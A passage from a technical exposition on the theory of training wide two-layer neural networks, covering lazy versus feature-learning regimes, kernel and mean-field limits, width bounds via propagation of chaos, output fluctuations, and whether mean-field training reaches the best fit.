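is much smaller than 1. Here Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives of h, and ‖αh(w₀) − y‖ is the initial distance to the target. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training can also be lazy when κ is large.

For a two-layer network with random initial neurons whose outputs have mean zero, they find that κ is on average at most of order 1/√m + 1/α. The 1/√m term comes from the random initial output, which training has to cancel, and the 1/α term comes from the target. With α = 1, the bound stays of order one at any width. Widening the network makes training lazy only if α also grows.

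Larger initial weights have the same effect as a larger multiplier. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the output by λ². Tripling the initial weights is therefore like multiplying α by nine, apart from a change in the units of time.

Chizat and colleagues make the argument rigorous for gradient flow on smooth models. If the initial output is zero, then over any fixed training time the parameters move by order 1/α, as does the gap between the model's output and that of its linearization. If the model also has enough parameters to fit any nearby targets and the loss is strongly convex, as the squared loss is, the output gap stays of order 1/α for all time and the model fits the targets exponentially fast.

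A model with too few parameters also trains lazily for large α, but it generally reaches only a local minimum. Parameters farther from w₀ might fit better, but lazy training does not reach them. This happened in an experiment with 50 neurons and 100 input variables, using fresh examples at each step. Training got stuck when the initial weights were large and worked well when they were small.

### An example with an exact solution

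Take a single input x = 1 and neurons with the identity as their activation function, so φ = aw. Draw a and w from standard normal distributions and pair every neuron (a, w) with a neuron (−a, w), so that the output starts at exactly zero. The loss is ½(1 − f)². The equations of motion are

da/dt = (1 − f) w/α and dw/dt = (1 − f) a/α.

Adding and subtracting them separates the variables: the sum a + w grows at the relative rate (1 − f)/α, and the difference a − w shrinks at the same relative rate. Let s be the integral of (1 − f)/α over time. Then a + w is eˢ times its initial value and a − w is e⁻ˢ times its initial value. Since aw = [(a + w)² − (a − w)²]/4, and both squares start with an average of 2 in a very wide network, the output is

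f = α sinh(2s).

The kernel is the average of a² + w², which is 2 cosh(2s). The identity cosh² = 1 + sinh² turns this into K = 2√(1 + f²/α²), so

df/dt = 2(1 − f) √(1 + f²/α²).

The square root is the only difference from training with a fixed kernel of 2. Training ends at f = 1, where the kernel is 2√(1 + 1/α²).

| α | Final kernel (initially 2) | Growth of a + w | Time to reach f = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
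| 1 | 2.83 | 55% | 1.80 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 5% | 2.29 |
| 100 | 2.0001 | 0.5% | 2.30 |

In this example κ is 1/(2α), or 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 for the three rows, which is close to the growth of a + w. The kernel changes much less than the weights because the growth of a + w and the shrinking of a − w nearly cancel, leaving a relative change of about 1/(2α²). In a network of 10,000 neurons, the random draw of the initial weights shifts the kernel by about 0.03, more than training does at α = 10.

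For a target y instead of 1, the final kernel is 2√(1 + y²/α²) and κ is y/(2α), so both depend only on the ratio y/α. If a network with α = 100 is trained to predict a length of 1 metre, its kernel hardly changes. If we record the same length as 100 centimetres, the kernel rises by 41%, as it does with α = 1 and a target of 1. The formula also gives the final kernels in the earlier examples with a target of 2, which are 2√5 at α = 1 and 2√(1 + 4/m) at α = √m.

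Making α smaller than 1 makes the neurons move more. At α = 0.1 and a target of 1, a + w grows 4.5-fold and the kernel rises from 2 to 20.1. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) gives a heuristic reason. When α is small, neurons of ordinary size cannot produce a large enough output, so the weights must grow until they can. If every layer grows by the same factor, a network with one hidden layer needs a factor of about 1/√α, and the kernel grows like 1/α. The example agrees with both estimates.

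A larger kernel requires smaller steps, so dividing the learning rate by α² makes the steps too large when α is below 1. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) multiplies a base learning rate by 1/α² for α > 1 and by α^(−2/L) for α < 1, where L is the number of layers. For two layers and α = 0.1, the factor is 10 rather than 100. This fits the example, where the kernel ends about ten times as large as it began.

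Besides the multiplier, a difference in size between the layers' weights can make training lazy, even when the initial weights are small overall, according to *From Lazy to Rich* (2024). In the example, multiplying every a by 10 and dividing every w by 10 leaves all the neuron outputs unchanged but raises the initial kernel to 100.01. With α = 1 and a target of 1, training then raises the kernel only to 100.03.

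### Kernel behaviour first, mean-field behaviour later

Mei and colleagues prove how closely the infinite-width network follows the fixed-kernel solution. Let r*(t) be the residual that training with the initial kernel K₀ would give. If only the input weights train,

‖r(t) − r*(t)‖ ≤ C (d + 1)^(3/2) t²/α,

where ‖·‖ is the root mean square over the data and d + 1 is the number of parameters per neuron. The constant C depends on the smoothness of the activation function, the initial loss and bounds on the targets and initial output weights. If the output weights train too, the bound has an extra factor (1 + c t/α)³, where c depends on the initial loss. This factor matters only once t is comparable to α.

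The square of the time comes from two accumulations. The loss never increases, so the force on each neuron stays bounded and the neuron moves a distance of at most order t/α. The kernel has then changed by at most order t/α as well. Write K and K₀ for the operators that multiply a function by the kernel and average over the data. The difference v = r − r* satisfies

dv/dt = −Kv + (K₀ − K) r*.

The term −Kv cannot make v grow, because K has no negative eigenvalues. The other term adds to v at a rate of at most order t/α, and integrating gives a bound of order t²/α. For models trained with the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues obtain a bound of the same form, with the number of steps in place of t.

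The theorem assumes bounded, smooth activation functions, so it does not cover the ReLU. It applies to the whole distribution of inputs as well as to a finite training set. Its constants are pessimistic; for d = 100, the factor (d + 1)^(3/2) is already about 1,000. In the example with φ = aw, the error is also smaller than the theorem's bound, because symmetric output weights remove the correction of order 1/α and leave one of order 1/α². The expansion of Yu and Spiliopoulos shows the same cancellation for exponents between 1/2 and 1.

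For fixed t, the bound goes to zero as α grows, but for fixed α it grows with t, and the neurons may have moved a distance of order one by a time of order α. Mei and colleagues conclude that, for a suitable scaling of the initialization, kernel behaviour appears at the start of a run and mean-field behaviour appears later. They contrast this with a view that attributes the difference between the two regimes to the initial output weights.

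The later stage occurs only if the network has not already fit the target. At α = 100 with a target of 1, the φ = aw network finishes in about 2.3 units of time, long before its neurons could move far. With α = 10 and a target of 100, both stages are visible. The kernel stays within 10% of its initial value for about 0.02 units of time, while the output climbs to 4.6. The kernel then grows in proportion to the output and ends at 20.1. The network reaches 99% of the target after 0.37 units of time, compared with 2.30 for a fixed kernel.

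A small kernel eigenvalue can also prolong training into the later stage. A residual component with eigenvalue λ takes a time of about 1/λ to decay. At α = 100, a component with λ = 0.1 decays while the kernel is still close to K₀, but one with λ = 0.001 lasts long enough for the kernel to change.

Geiger and colleagues use a heuristic argument to get the same time scale for networks of any depth. Training is nearly linear until a time of order α in the notation used here. If the network has fitted the data by then, training stays lazy throughout. Otherwise the weights and hidden activations change by order one and training becomes nonlinear.

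Neurons can move in the later stage without improving predictions. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies a network with a factor 1/m whose output weights all start at a constant times √m, which puts it in the kernel regime. The target is a function of the input's component along one hidden direction, plus noise. The number of input variables d and the number of examples are both very large, with the number of examples proportional to md.

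Training in this network has up to three stages. In the first, which follows the kernel theory, the input weights move by order 1/√m, and the training and test errors fall together until the network has learned the linear part of the target. In the second, which takes about m times as long, the input weights move by order one, but at right angles to the hidden direction. The training error falls because the network is fitting noise and details of the particular examples, while the test error does not change. If the output weights were too small for an exact fit, there is a third stage, longer by another factor of m, in which they grow until the training error reaches zero.

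The opposite order can also happen. When the output weights start at order one, as in the mean-field limit, the same kind of network finds the hidden direction early and starts to fit the noise much later, as its output weights grow to order √m. The test error rises to that of a kernel method with a data-independent kernel, so the network has lost the feature it had learned.

Montanari and Urbani derive these stages using a method from statistical physics, after replacing the network's errors on the examples with Gaussian random functions that have the same mean and covariance. The derivation is not a full proof for the original network, but their simulations of actual two-layer networks agree well with it. Their data are also hard for the kernel regime, because with so many input variables the fixed kernel can learn only the linear part of the target from the available examples.

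### The order of the limits

The kernel limit requires both m and α to go to infinity, and the result depends on how they do so. With random, unpaired neurons whose outputs have mean zero, the initial output is α/m times a sum of typical size √m, so it is of order α/√m. If m goes to infinity first, with α fixed, the network starts from the zero function, and sending α to infinity afterwards keeps the kernel fixed during training. If instead α = √m as m grows, the initial output stays of order one and approaches the random Gaussian function that Neal found.

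| How m and α grow | Initial output | Kernel in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| m → ∞, then α → ∞ | 0 | K₀ |
| α = m^(1/4), m → ∞ | 0 | K₀ |
| α = √m, m → ∞ | random, of order one | K₀ |
| α → ∞ at fixed m, paired neurons | 0 | random, about 1/√m from K₀ |

The row with α = m^(1/4) corresponds to γ = 3/4. The network's output starts from zero in this row even though α grows with m, so whether it starts from zero depends on whether α/√m goes to zero.

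With α = √m, part of the random initial function also remains after training, which follows from the earlier formula for the final output in the kernel limit. It contributes a term proportional to the square of the initial output weights in Montanari and Urbani's formula for the test error after the kernel stage.

Pairing neurons with opposite output weights makes the initial output zero in every case. Geiger and colleagues got the same result by subtracting the initial function from the network's output throughout training. Without the subtraction, their training did not converge for α much larger than √m, where the initial output is far larger than the targets.

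The last row of the table does not require infinite width. With paired neurons, increasing α at a fixed width freezes the kernel at the value set by the network's random initial weights. Networks with different initial weights then give different predictions, although each is nearly linear in its parameters. Mei and colleagues prefer to take m to infinity first because this removes the randomness, so they can follow the change from mean-field to kernel behaviour by varying α alone.

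### A network of 200 neurons

Simon and colleagues illustrated the effect of α at a modest width by training a 200-neuron ReLU network, the student, to reproduce the output of a fixed three-neuron network, the teacher. The inputs were two-dimensional, so each neuron's input weights could be plotted as a point in the plane.

With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew substantially and gathered around the directions of the three teacher neurons. With α = 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell. The weights have to grow at α = 0.1 because 200 neurons of ordinary size produce an output of order 0.1 at most. As in the φ = aw example, growth is self-reinforcing because a larger output weight makes the input weights move faster, and vice versa. The neurons that best match the remaining error therefore outgrow the others.

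The experiment reproduces one by Chizat and colleagues, who varied the size of the initial weights instead of an explicit multiplier. Their student also had 200 neurons and was trained on 200 examples. Its output was a plain sum of neuron outputs, and its initial weights had standard deviation τ = 0.1 or τ = 2. Rescaling the weights to standard deviation 1 gives α = mτ², so these runs correspond to α = 2 and α = 800.

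In the large-weight runs, the neurons moved slightly more without pairing than with it. At α = 800, an unpaired network starts with an output of order 800/√200, or about 57, which training has to cancel before the network can fit targets of order one. Each neuron therefore moves by roughly 0.07 of its initial size, compared with about 0.001 with pairing. This movement is still small, so the unpaired run also looks lazy.

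The two experiments are individual runs in two dimensions, where a few hundred neurons cover all directions densely. They show how the regimes differ, but not the value of α at which one changes into the other. Geiger and colleagues varied α over many orders of magnitude in deeper networks trained on images, and found the crossover at α of order one for every width they tried.

*Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) defines "feature learning strength" as the inverse of the effective factor on the output, so a small α means strong feature learning. It notes that intermediate strengths tend to give the best predictions in practice, and that stronger feature learning generally takes more training steps.

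## Estimating how wide the network must be

The mean-field equation describes infinitely many neurons. To use it for a network of 10,000, we need to know how much the network's output differs from the limit's. The random draw of the initial neurons creates a difference of about 1/√m, which training can magnify. A proof that bounds how much training magnifies the difference gives a width that is guaranteed to be large enough. For long training runs, this width is often vastly larger than the width at which simulations agree with the limit.

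### Pairing real neurons with ideal ones

The standard proof follows two sets of m neurons. The real neurons θᵢ form a network whose output is scaled by 1/m, and each has velocity −∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ̂), which depends on all the others through ρ̂. The ideal neurons θ̄ᵢ have velocity −∇Ψ(θ̄ᵢ; ρ), where ρ solves the mean-field equation. An ideal neuron's velocity therefore depends on the residual of the infinite network but not on the other ideal neurons. We draw m starting points independently from ρ₀ and place one real and one ideal neuron at each, a pairing that probabilists call a coupling.

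Because ρ is not random, the ideal neurons stay independent, and each has the distribution ρ at time t. If every real neuron stays close to its ideal partner, any fixed number of real neurons, say three, are nearly independent when m is large, a property called propagation of chaos.

Let Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ be the separation of pair i, which starts at zero. Three things can make it grow:

1. The two neurons of the pair are in different places, so the same landscape pushes them differently.
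2. The other real neurons have left their partners, which changes the residual that neuron i responds to.
3. Even the ideal neurons are only a sample of m points from ρ, and an average over the sample differs from the average over ρ by about 1/√m.

If the forces vary smoothly, the first two effects together contribute at most a constant C times the largest separation δ. The sampling error contributes at most b/√m for some constant b. So

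dδ/dt ≤ Cδ + b/√m, which gives δ(t) ≤ (b/C√m)(e^(Ct) − 1).

This last step uses Grönwall's inequality. With C = b = 1 and 10,000 neurons, the bound is 0.017 at t = 1, 1.5 at t = 5 and 220 at t = 10. Since the parameters are of order one, the bound is useless by t = 5. Keeping it below a fixed tolerance requires a width that grows like e^(2Ct), so each additional unit of time multiplies the required width by 7.4 if C = 1 and by 55 if C = 2.

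The argument is pessimistic because it applies the fastest possible growth to every neuron at every moment and leaves out any forces that might pull the pairs back together.

### The bound of 2019

In their 2019 paper, Mei and colleagues made the coupling argument explicit for stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at every step. Their proof compares the mean-field density with the ideal neurons, the ideal neurons with real neurons under gradient flow, gradient flow with gradient descent in finite steps, and gradient descent with stochastic gradient descent. The number of neurons limits the accuracy of the first two comparisons, and the step size ε limits that of the last two.

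Suppose that the output weights stay fixed and only the input weights train. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−z²), the loss of the real network differs from the mean-field loss at every step up to time T by at most

K e^(KT) (√(log m) + z)/√m + K e^(KT) (√(d + 1 + log m) + z) √ε.

The constant K depends on the sizes of the targets, the activation function and the initial output weights, and on how smoothly V and U vary. The theorem requires a bounded activation function, so it does not apply to the ReLU.

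The first term contains the width but not the number of input variables d. Their 2018 bound required many more neurons than input variables. For the two Gaussians with the same mean, the new bound reduces the sufficient width from order d to a constant. One would hope for this, because Barron's classical theorem on how well the best network of width m can approximate a smooth function also does not involve d directly. But the new bound is free of dimension only if K stays bounded as d grows, which depends on the data.

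The second term contains d, and it is small only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Each step uses one example, so the number of examples must grow in proportion to d. With K = 1, T = 1, z = 2 (which gives 98% confidence) and each term limited to at most 0.1, a width of about 20,000 is sufficient whether d is 100 or 1,000, while the number of steps rises from about 120,000 to about 840,000.

If the output weights are also trained, T³ replaces T in both exponents. A rough calculation explains the cube. The output weights grow at a bounded rate, so they may reach a size of order t by time t. The force on a neuron's input weights contains products of two output weights, so its sensitivity C can be of order t², and integrating C from 0 to T gives a quantity of order T³.

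The next table gives the width at which the first term falls to 0.1, again for K = 1 and z = 2.

| Time T | Output weights fixed | Output weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 160,000 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 1.3 million | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 9 × 10⁷ | 10¹¹³ |

These widths are sufficient, but the theorem gives no reason to think they are necessary. For fixed output weights, it guarantees accuracy at width m only up to a time of order log m, which is of order log d when m is a power of d.

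### Targets that take longer to learn

Some targets take much longer than log d to learn. A standard example is the single-index target, which depends on the input x only through its component x·w* along one hidden direction w*. For Gaussian inputs, theorists expand such a function in Hermite polynomials, much as they expand a periodic function in sines and cosines. The information exponent p is the lowest nonzero degree that appears in the expansion. The larger p is, the less a neuron learns about w* while it still points in a random direction.

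Let u be the overlap between a neuron's direction and w*. It starts near 1/√d and grows at a rate of about u^(p−1). For p = 4 and d = 100, u takes about 50 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 1, and it is small for most of that time. A small error in u grows at the relative rate 3u². Grönwall's inequality applies the largest value of this rate, 3, to the whole period, which gives an error growth factor of more than 10⁶⁴. The true factor is (1/0.1)³ = 1,000, because the error grows slowly while u is small.

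Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, build on this observation. Their neurons have no output weights, and their input weight vectors keep length 1 throughout training. To first order, and leaving out the correction that keeps the lengths fixed, the separations obey

dΔᵢ/dt = BᵢΔᵢ − (1/m) Σⱼ GᵢⱼΔⱼ + eᵢ,

with Bᵢ = E[r ∇²φ(x; θ̄ᵢ)] and Gᵢⱼ = E[∇φ(x; θ̄ᵢ) ∇φ(x; θ̄ⱼ)ᵀ]. The source eᵢ contains the sampling errors, of order 1/√m from the neurons and 1/√n from n training examples.

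The matrix Bᵢ describes the curvature of the landscape at neuron i, which pulls the pair together in a valley and drives it apart on a ridge. The sum over j describes the interaction between neurons, and on its own it never increases the mean squared separation. The separations change the network's output at x by (1/m) Σⱼ ∇φ(x; θ̄ⱼ)·Δⱼ. If this change makes the output too high, the residual falls, and every neuron then moves in a direction that lowers the output. Grönwall's inequality ignores this damping because it uses only the size of the interaction.

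The interaction can also make errors worse by passing them from one neuron to another. Suppose that neuron 1 starts to turn towards w* early and its separation grows a thousandfold. It then disturbs neuron 2, which turns later and magnifies the disturbance another thousandfold, and so on. The total error could grow exponentially even though no single neuron magnifies errors by more than a factor of 1,000.

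Glasgow and colleagues rule this out by assumption. Their target is a teacher network with finitely many neurons, and they make four main assumptions:

- Moving one ideal neuron slightly changes its later position by a factor that is at most polynomial in d and the training time T.
- An error in one neuron disturbs the neurons that are still far from every teacher neuron at an average rate of at most order 1/T, so the disturbance over a whole run stays of order one.
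- Near each teacher neuron, the landscape is a valley whose curvature is at least proportional to the remaining distance between the output and the target.
- The problem is symmetric enough that some rotation leaves it unchanged and carries any given teacher neuron to any other.

The first three can be checked in the mean-field limit, without simulating a finite network. Given these assumptions and some technical conditions, the average distance between real and ideal neurons is at most a polynomial in d and t, divided by the smaller of √m and √n. Without the valley assumption, the argument would allow errors to grow like e^(√(CT)), which is slower than e^(CT) but faster than any polynomial.

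The main application is to single-index targets with p ≥ 4, where the activation function is the same even polynomial as the target. Training reaches a fixed accuracy in time of order d^((p−2)/2), and a width of d^(13p) and d^(11p) examples are enough for the network to follow the infinite-width limit for that long. This width is polynomial in d, but for d = 32 and p = 4 it is about 2 × 10⁷⁸.

Simulations by the same group suggest that a tiny fraction of this width is enough. The group trained a network of width m alongside a much wider one, starting the smaller network from a copy of some of the wider one's neurons. For d = 32, the mean squared difference between the outputs fell at least as fast as 1/m, starting from their smallest width of 4,096. This held for the single-index target and for targets that violate the assumptions, such as the product of four input signs. The group looked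 for a target for which the approximation fails and did not find one. They did not vary d and T enough to show that the error grows only polynomially in them.

Keeping the weight vectors at length 1 matters because, if neurons can grow without bound, the infinite-width limit may learn from neurons too rare to appear in a network of practical width. Take p = 4, d = 10,000 and a homogeneous activation function, meaning that multiplying the weight vector by c > 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. A typical neuron starts with an overlap of about 0.01 with w*, and fewer than one in 10²² has an overlap above 0.1. An infinite network still has a positive fraction of such neurons, and they can grow exponentially until they dominate the output. Glasgow and colleagues estimate that, ignoring constants, the infinite network then learns in time √d = 100, whereas a network of polynomial width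 needs time d = 10,000.

### A bound for all times

The bounds given so far get worse as training continues. Researchers have proved bounds that hold for all times by adding noise to each neuron's motion, but the noise often makes training exponentially slow. In *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, Glasgow and Bruna (2026) prove such a bound without noise, using how fast the infinite-width network's loss falls.

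Their starting point is the matrix Bᵢ = E[r ∇²φ(x; θ̄ᵢ)], which contains the residual. Let ℓ(t) be the excess loss of the infinite network, meaning its mean squared distance from the best possible prediction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Bᵢ is at most C√ℓ(t). As the network fits the target, the landscape flattens and the separations stop growing. The total magnification is then at most

exp(C ∫ √ℓ(t) dt)

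instead of e^(Ct). This stays finite for all time if the integral of √ℓ does. When ℓ falls like t^(−c), its square root falls like t^(−c/2), and the integral is finite exactly when c is greater than 2. The table shows the magnification between t = 1 and t = 10,000 for C = 1.

| Excess loss | √ℓ added up over time | Magnification |
|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ | 1.98 | 7 |
| t⁻² | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| t⁻¹ | 198 | 10⁸⁶ |
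| 1 (no progress) | 9,999 | 10⁴³⁴² |

A finite magnification is not enough to complete the proof, because the sampling error keeps perturbing the neurons even after the loss has become small, so the bound on the separations still grows like t/√m. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound only the difference between the two outputs, rather than the distance between each neuron and its partner. Mathematicians call this kind of result weak propagation of chaos.

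They argue that this is easier because neurons can drift a long way in directions that barely affect the output. In a single direction, the separation X obeys dX/dt = −λX + e, where λ is the strength of the damping and e is a constant push, so X tends to e/λ. The separation changes the output by √λ X, because the damping in a direction comes from the effect of that direction on the output. For the same reason, the push is at most √λ times the sampling error in the output. With 10,000 neurons this error is about 0.01, so for λ = 10⁻⁶ the push can be as large as 10⁻⁵. The separation then approaches 10, which is very large, but it changes the output by only 0.01.

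This picture neglects terms of second order in the separations, which the proof can control only up to a time of about m^(1/6), or 10 units for a million neurons. From then on it uses a different fact, namely that gradient flow never increases the loss of the real network. If both networks are already close to the target at time m^(1/6), they remain close to it and therefore to each other. So the final bound on the squared output difference cannot be better than the loss at that time, which is m^(−c/6). Up to logarithms, the result for c > 2 is a bound of order

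(d/m)^(min(c, 6)/6)

at all times. If the loss falls like t⁻⁶ or faster, the squared difference is of order 1/m, as good as a fresh random sample of neurons. For t⁻³ it is of order m^(−1/2), so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many neurons instead of 10 times.

Even at the threshold, where the loss falls exactly like t⁻², the magnification is only a power of t, and Glasgow and Bruna still get a bound that decreases with m, with an exponent of 1/(3 + 5C). For slower decay, they have neither a proof nor a counterexample. They note that the loss seems to decay this slowly in many practical tasks, judging from measured scaling laws.

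The constants are also large. In the bound for c > 2, a factor of exp(20C(B + c/(c − 2))) multiplies d/m, where B is the time before the loss starts to fall quickly. With C = B = 1 and c = 6, this factor is about 5 × 10²¹. The theorem therefore shows which quantities the width depends on, but it isn't useful for choosing the width of an actual network.

If B is of order log d, as it is for single-index targets with p = 2, the factor is a power of d, so a width polynomial in d is enough. For targets with p of 4 or more, B is itself a power of d, so the factor is exponentially large. The 2025 theorem covers some of these harder targets but not those with p = 2.

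The 2026 theorem drops the requirements of symmetry, valleys and finitely many teacher neurons. It relies instead on the condition on the loss, which implies that some density fits the target exactly and that the infinite network converges to it. The theorem covers smooth activation functions that grow at most linearly, and it allows a finite number of examples and a finite step size. It assumes that the output weights are fixed. Glasgow and Bruna expect it to hold when those weights are trained too, but have not checked every detail.

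Their experiments test whether the loss falls fast enough. They first trained both layers of a ReLU network of width 32,768, as a stand-in for the infinite one, on four single-index targets of increasing smoothness. With 128 input variables, the running integral of √ℓ levelled off for all four targets by time 512, but with two input variables it kept growing for the least smooth target. This agrees with other work on a closely related problem, where the convergence rate for that target is exactly the borderline t⁻². They also solved the mean-field dynamics on a grid for neurons on an ordinary sphere. The loss fell fast enough for smooth target densities but not for a density concentrated on a small set, although it still went to zero in that case.

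The ReLU does not meet the theorem's smoothness conditions, so these experiments test only the assumption about the loss. A finite run also cannot show that an integral converges. If ℓ falls like t⁻², the integral diverges, but each doubling of the training time adds only about 0.7 times a constant, which is easy to mistake for convergence.

### The size of the error itself

A bound says how large the error could be, while a central limit theorem describes its actual distribution in a very wide network. Let g = √m(ρ̂ − ρ) be the scaled deviation from the moving density ρ, and let q(x) = ∫ φ(x; θ) g(dθ) be the corresponding deviation of the output. A network of width m then has an output of about f(x) + q(x)/√m, where f is the output of the limit. At the start, q is a Gaussian random function with mean zero. Afterwards, as m goes to infinity, it satisfies

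dq(x)/dt = E[r(x′) K(x, x′; g)] − E[q(x′) K(x, x′; ρ)].

Here K(x, x′; g) is the neural tangent kernel integral with g in place of ρ. It measures how far the finite network's kernel is from its limit. The equation is linear in g and q, so the deviation stays Gaussian.

The first term creates new errors, because a network whose kernel is slightly wrong learns at slightly the wrong speed. This term disappears with the residual, when there is nothing left to learn. The second term is the damping that is missing from the coupling argument. It reduces q in the same way that training with the kernel K reduces a residual, and it continues after the residual has gone.

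Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, who derive this description formally, conclude that the fluctuations stay bounded at all times and can shrink late in training. If the density keeps some mass at every possible value of the input weights, K stays positive definite and the damping acts on every error in the output. The difference between the output and the target then falls from order 1/√m to order 1/m or less, if training lasts much longer than log m. The logarithm appears because the damping is exponential. For 10,000 neurons, reducing the difference from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes 4.6 units of time if the smallest relevant eigenvalue of K is 1, but 4,600 units if it is 0.001.

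In the earlier network with φ = aw and a single training example, training removes the error in the output at the training point, but the neurons still have a slightly different distribution from the limit. With 10,000 unpaired neurons, standard normal weights and a target of 1, the output starts about 0.01 away from the limit's output, and both end at exactly 1. The kernel starts about 0.02 away from its limiting value of 2 and ends about 0.014 away from its limiting value of 2.83.

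Chen, Rotskoff, Bruna and Vanden-Eijnden studied these fluctuations rigorously in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* (2020). Glasgow and Bruna describe the result as a bound on the long-run average of m times the squared output error for a fixed training set, which holds if the loss falls at least as fast as t⁻⁴. The proof takes the width to infinity before the time, so the second-order terms vanish and the 1/m rate can be reached with slower decay than the t⁻⁶ that Glasgow and Bruna need. But this order of limits means the result does not give the width a particular network needs. Its constant also depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the interaction between neurons at the end of training.

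Simulations by Glasgow and colleagues are consistent with this. In every case they tried, the squared output difference fell almost steadily over time, even though the average distance between paired neurons grew roughly in proportion to time.

### Errors from the data

Adding neurons does not remove the error that comes from the data. As m grows, a network trained repeatedly on the same n examples approaches the mean-field limit for those examples, not for the population they came from. In the 2025 and 2026 theorems, the sample changes the force on each neuron by at most order √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input variables. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.1, regardless of width.

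Drawing fresh examples at every step avoids this error but introduces noise. With m single-example steps per unit of time, the noise adds up to order 1/√m, the same order as the effect of the random initial neurons. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved a central limit theorem for this case in a companion to their mean-field paper. The limiting fluctuation is again Gaussian and satisfies a linear equation, now with a random driving term. Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2022) extended the theorem to batches of several examples and showed how the variance depends on batch size. Averaging over a batch of 100 makes the standard deviation of each step's noise ten times smaller.

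The late shrinking of the fluctuations reduces the final error only if the noise shrinks too. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden find that with a batch of m^(2β) examples per step, the final error is of order m^(−β) for β between 0 and 1. Batches larger than m² bring no further gain, because the error from the finite width then dominates. For 1,000 neurons, ignoring constants, a batch of 1,000 gives an error of about 0.03, and reaching 0.001 takes a batch of a million. Adding neurons may reduce the error with less computation than using such a large batch.

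They tested the predicted scaling on a target from the physics of disordered magnets, the energy of the spherical 3-spin model, which is a sum of products of three coordinates with random coefficients, for inputs on a sphere. A grid with ten points per direction would need 10²⁵ values for d = 25, so this target is demanding in high dimensions. They used one network whose neurons are Gaussian bumps around adjustable centres and another with ordinary sigmoid neurons. The error of both decreased with width as the theory predicts, in up to 25 dimensions. This supports the claim that the exponent does not get worse as the dimension rises, although the constant factor may.

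## Checking whether training in the limit reaches the best fit

Even if a wide network follows the mean-field limit closely, training in the limit may end at a poor fit. For noiseless training with the 1/m output scaling, nobody has ruled this out in general. The main theorems describe where training can end if it converges, and a few results give a convergence rate for training that starts close to the target.

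### Mixing neurons and moving them

As noted earlier, the loss is convex in the density, although it is not convex in the weights. Mix a density ρ with another density ρ′ in proportions 1 − s and s. The output changes from f to f + s(f′ − f), so the squared loss becomes

L((1 − s)ρ + sρ′) = L(ρ) + s [∫ Ψ dρ′ − ∫ Ψ dρ] + (s²/2) E[(f′ − f)²],

where Ψ is the potential for the density ρ. The coefficient of s² is never negative, so the loss is convex along every mixture. If ρ′ fits better than ρ, mixing in even a little of it lowers the loss.

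Gradient descent moves neurons instead of mixing densities, and the loss need not be convex along the path they take. For example, if the input is x = 1, the target is 1 and the activation is the identity, then φ = aw. The network fits perfectly when all the neurons are at (1, 1) or all are at (−1, −1), and any mixture of these two densities also fits perfectly. But if all the neurons move together in a straight line from one point to the other, they pass through (0, 0), where the output is zero and the loss is ½.

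The standard convergence theory for Wasserstein gradient flows requires geodesic convexity, which is convexity along such paths of moving mass. In *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) identify the lack of this convexity as the main obstacle to proving that training converges.

### Stationary densities and best densities

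Training stops when no neuron moves, so a density is stationary if

∇Ψ(θ; ρ) = 0 at every θ where ρ has mass.

The mixture formula gives the condition for a global minimum. No other density may have a lower average potential, so all the mass must lie where the potential is lowest:

Ψ(θ; ρ) = min Ψ(θ′; ρ) at every θ where ρ has mass, with the minimum over all θ′.

Because of convexity, this condition is both necessary and sufficient. It implies stationarity, but Mei and colleagues point out that the converse fails. Stationarity restricts only the slope of the potential, and only at parameter values that neurons already occupy.

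For neurons with a trainable output weight, Ψ = −a E[r σ(w·x)]. This is linear in a, so it has a minimum only if it is zero everywhere. The best density therefore satisfies

E[r σ(w·x)] = 0 for every w,

which means that no possible neuron could reduce the residual further. A stationary density satisfies this only for the input weights it contains.

A small example shows that training can stall before it reaches the best fit. Let the inputs be 1 and −1, equally likely, with target 1 for both, and suppose all the ReLU neurons are at (a, w) = (1, 1). The network then outputs 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, so the loss is 0.25. No neuron responds to x = −1, so the remaining error exerts no force on them and training stalls. The potential is 0 at every neuron but −0.5 at (1, −1). Moving 10% of the mass there in one jump would lower the loss to 0.205, but gradient descent cannot make this jump.

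Mei and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the lowest loss of a network with m neurons exceeds the lowest loss over all densities by at most order 1/m. A wide network can therefore fit the data almost as well as the best density, if training finds the right parameters.

### Mass in every direction

In the example, training would not have stalled if a few neurons had started at (1, −1). Let p be their share. By symmetry they stay at points (u, −u), and their contribution q = pu² to the output at x = −1 satisfies

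dq/dt = (1 − q) q.

This is the logistic equation. The contribution first grows exponentially and then levels off at the target.

| Initial share at (1, −1) | Time until q = 0.99 | Final size u |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 10 |
| One in a million | 18.4 | 1,000 |
| 0 | never | – |

Because this growth is self-reinforcing, a very small share is enough. In a continuous density, any positive share is enough.

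Chizat and Bach turned this mechanism into a theorem in 2018. In its simplest form, it makes three main assumptions:

- Multiplying a neuron's parameters by c > 0 multiplies its output by c². A ReLU neuron has this property, called 2-homogeneity, because a and w each contribute a factor c.
- The initial density has mass in every direction of parameter space, as a Gaussian does.
- The density converges to some limit as training continues.

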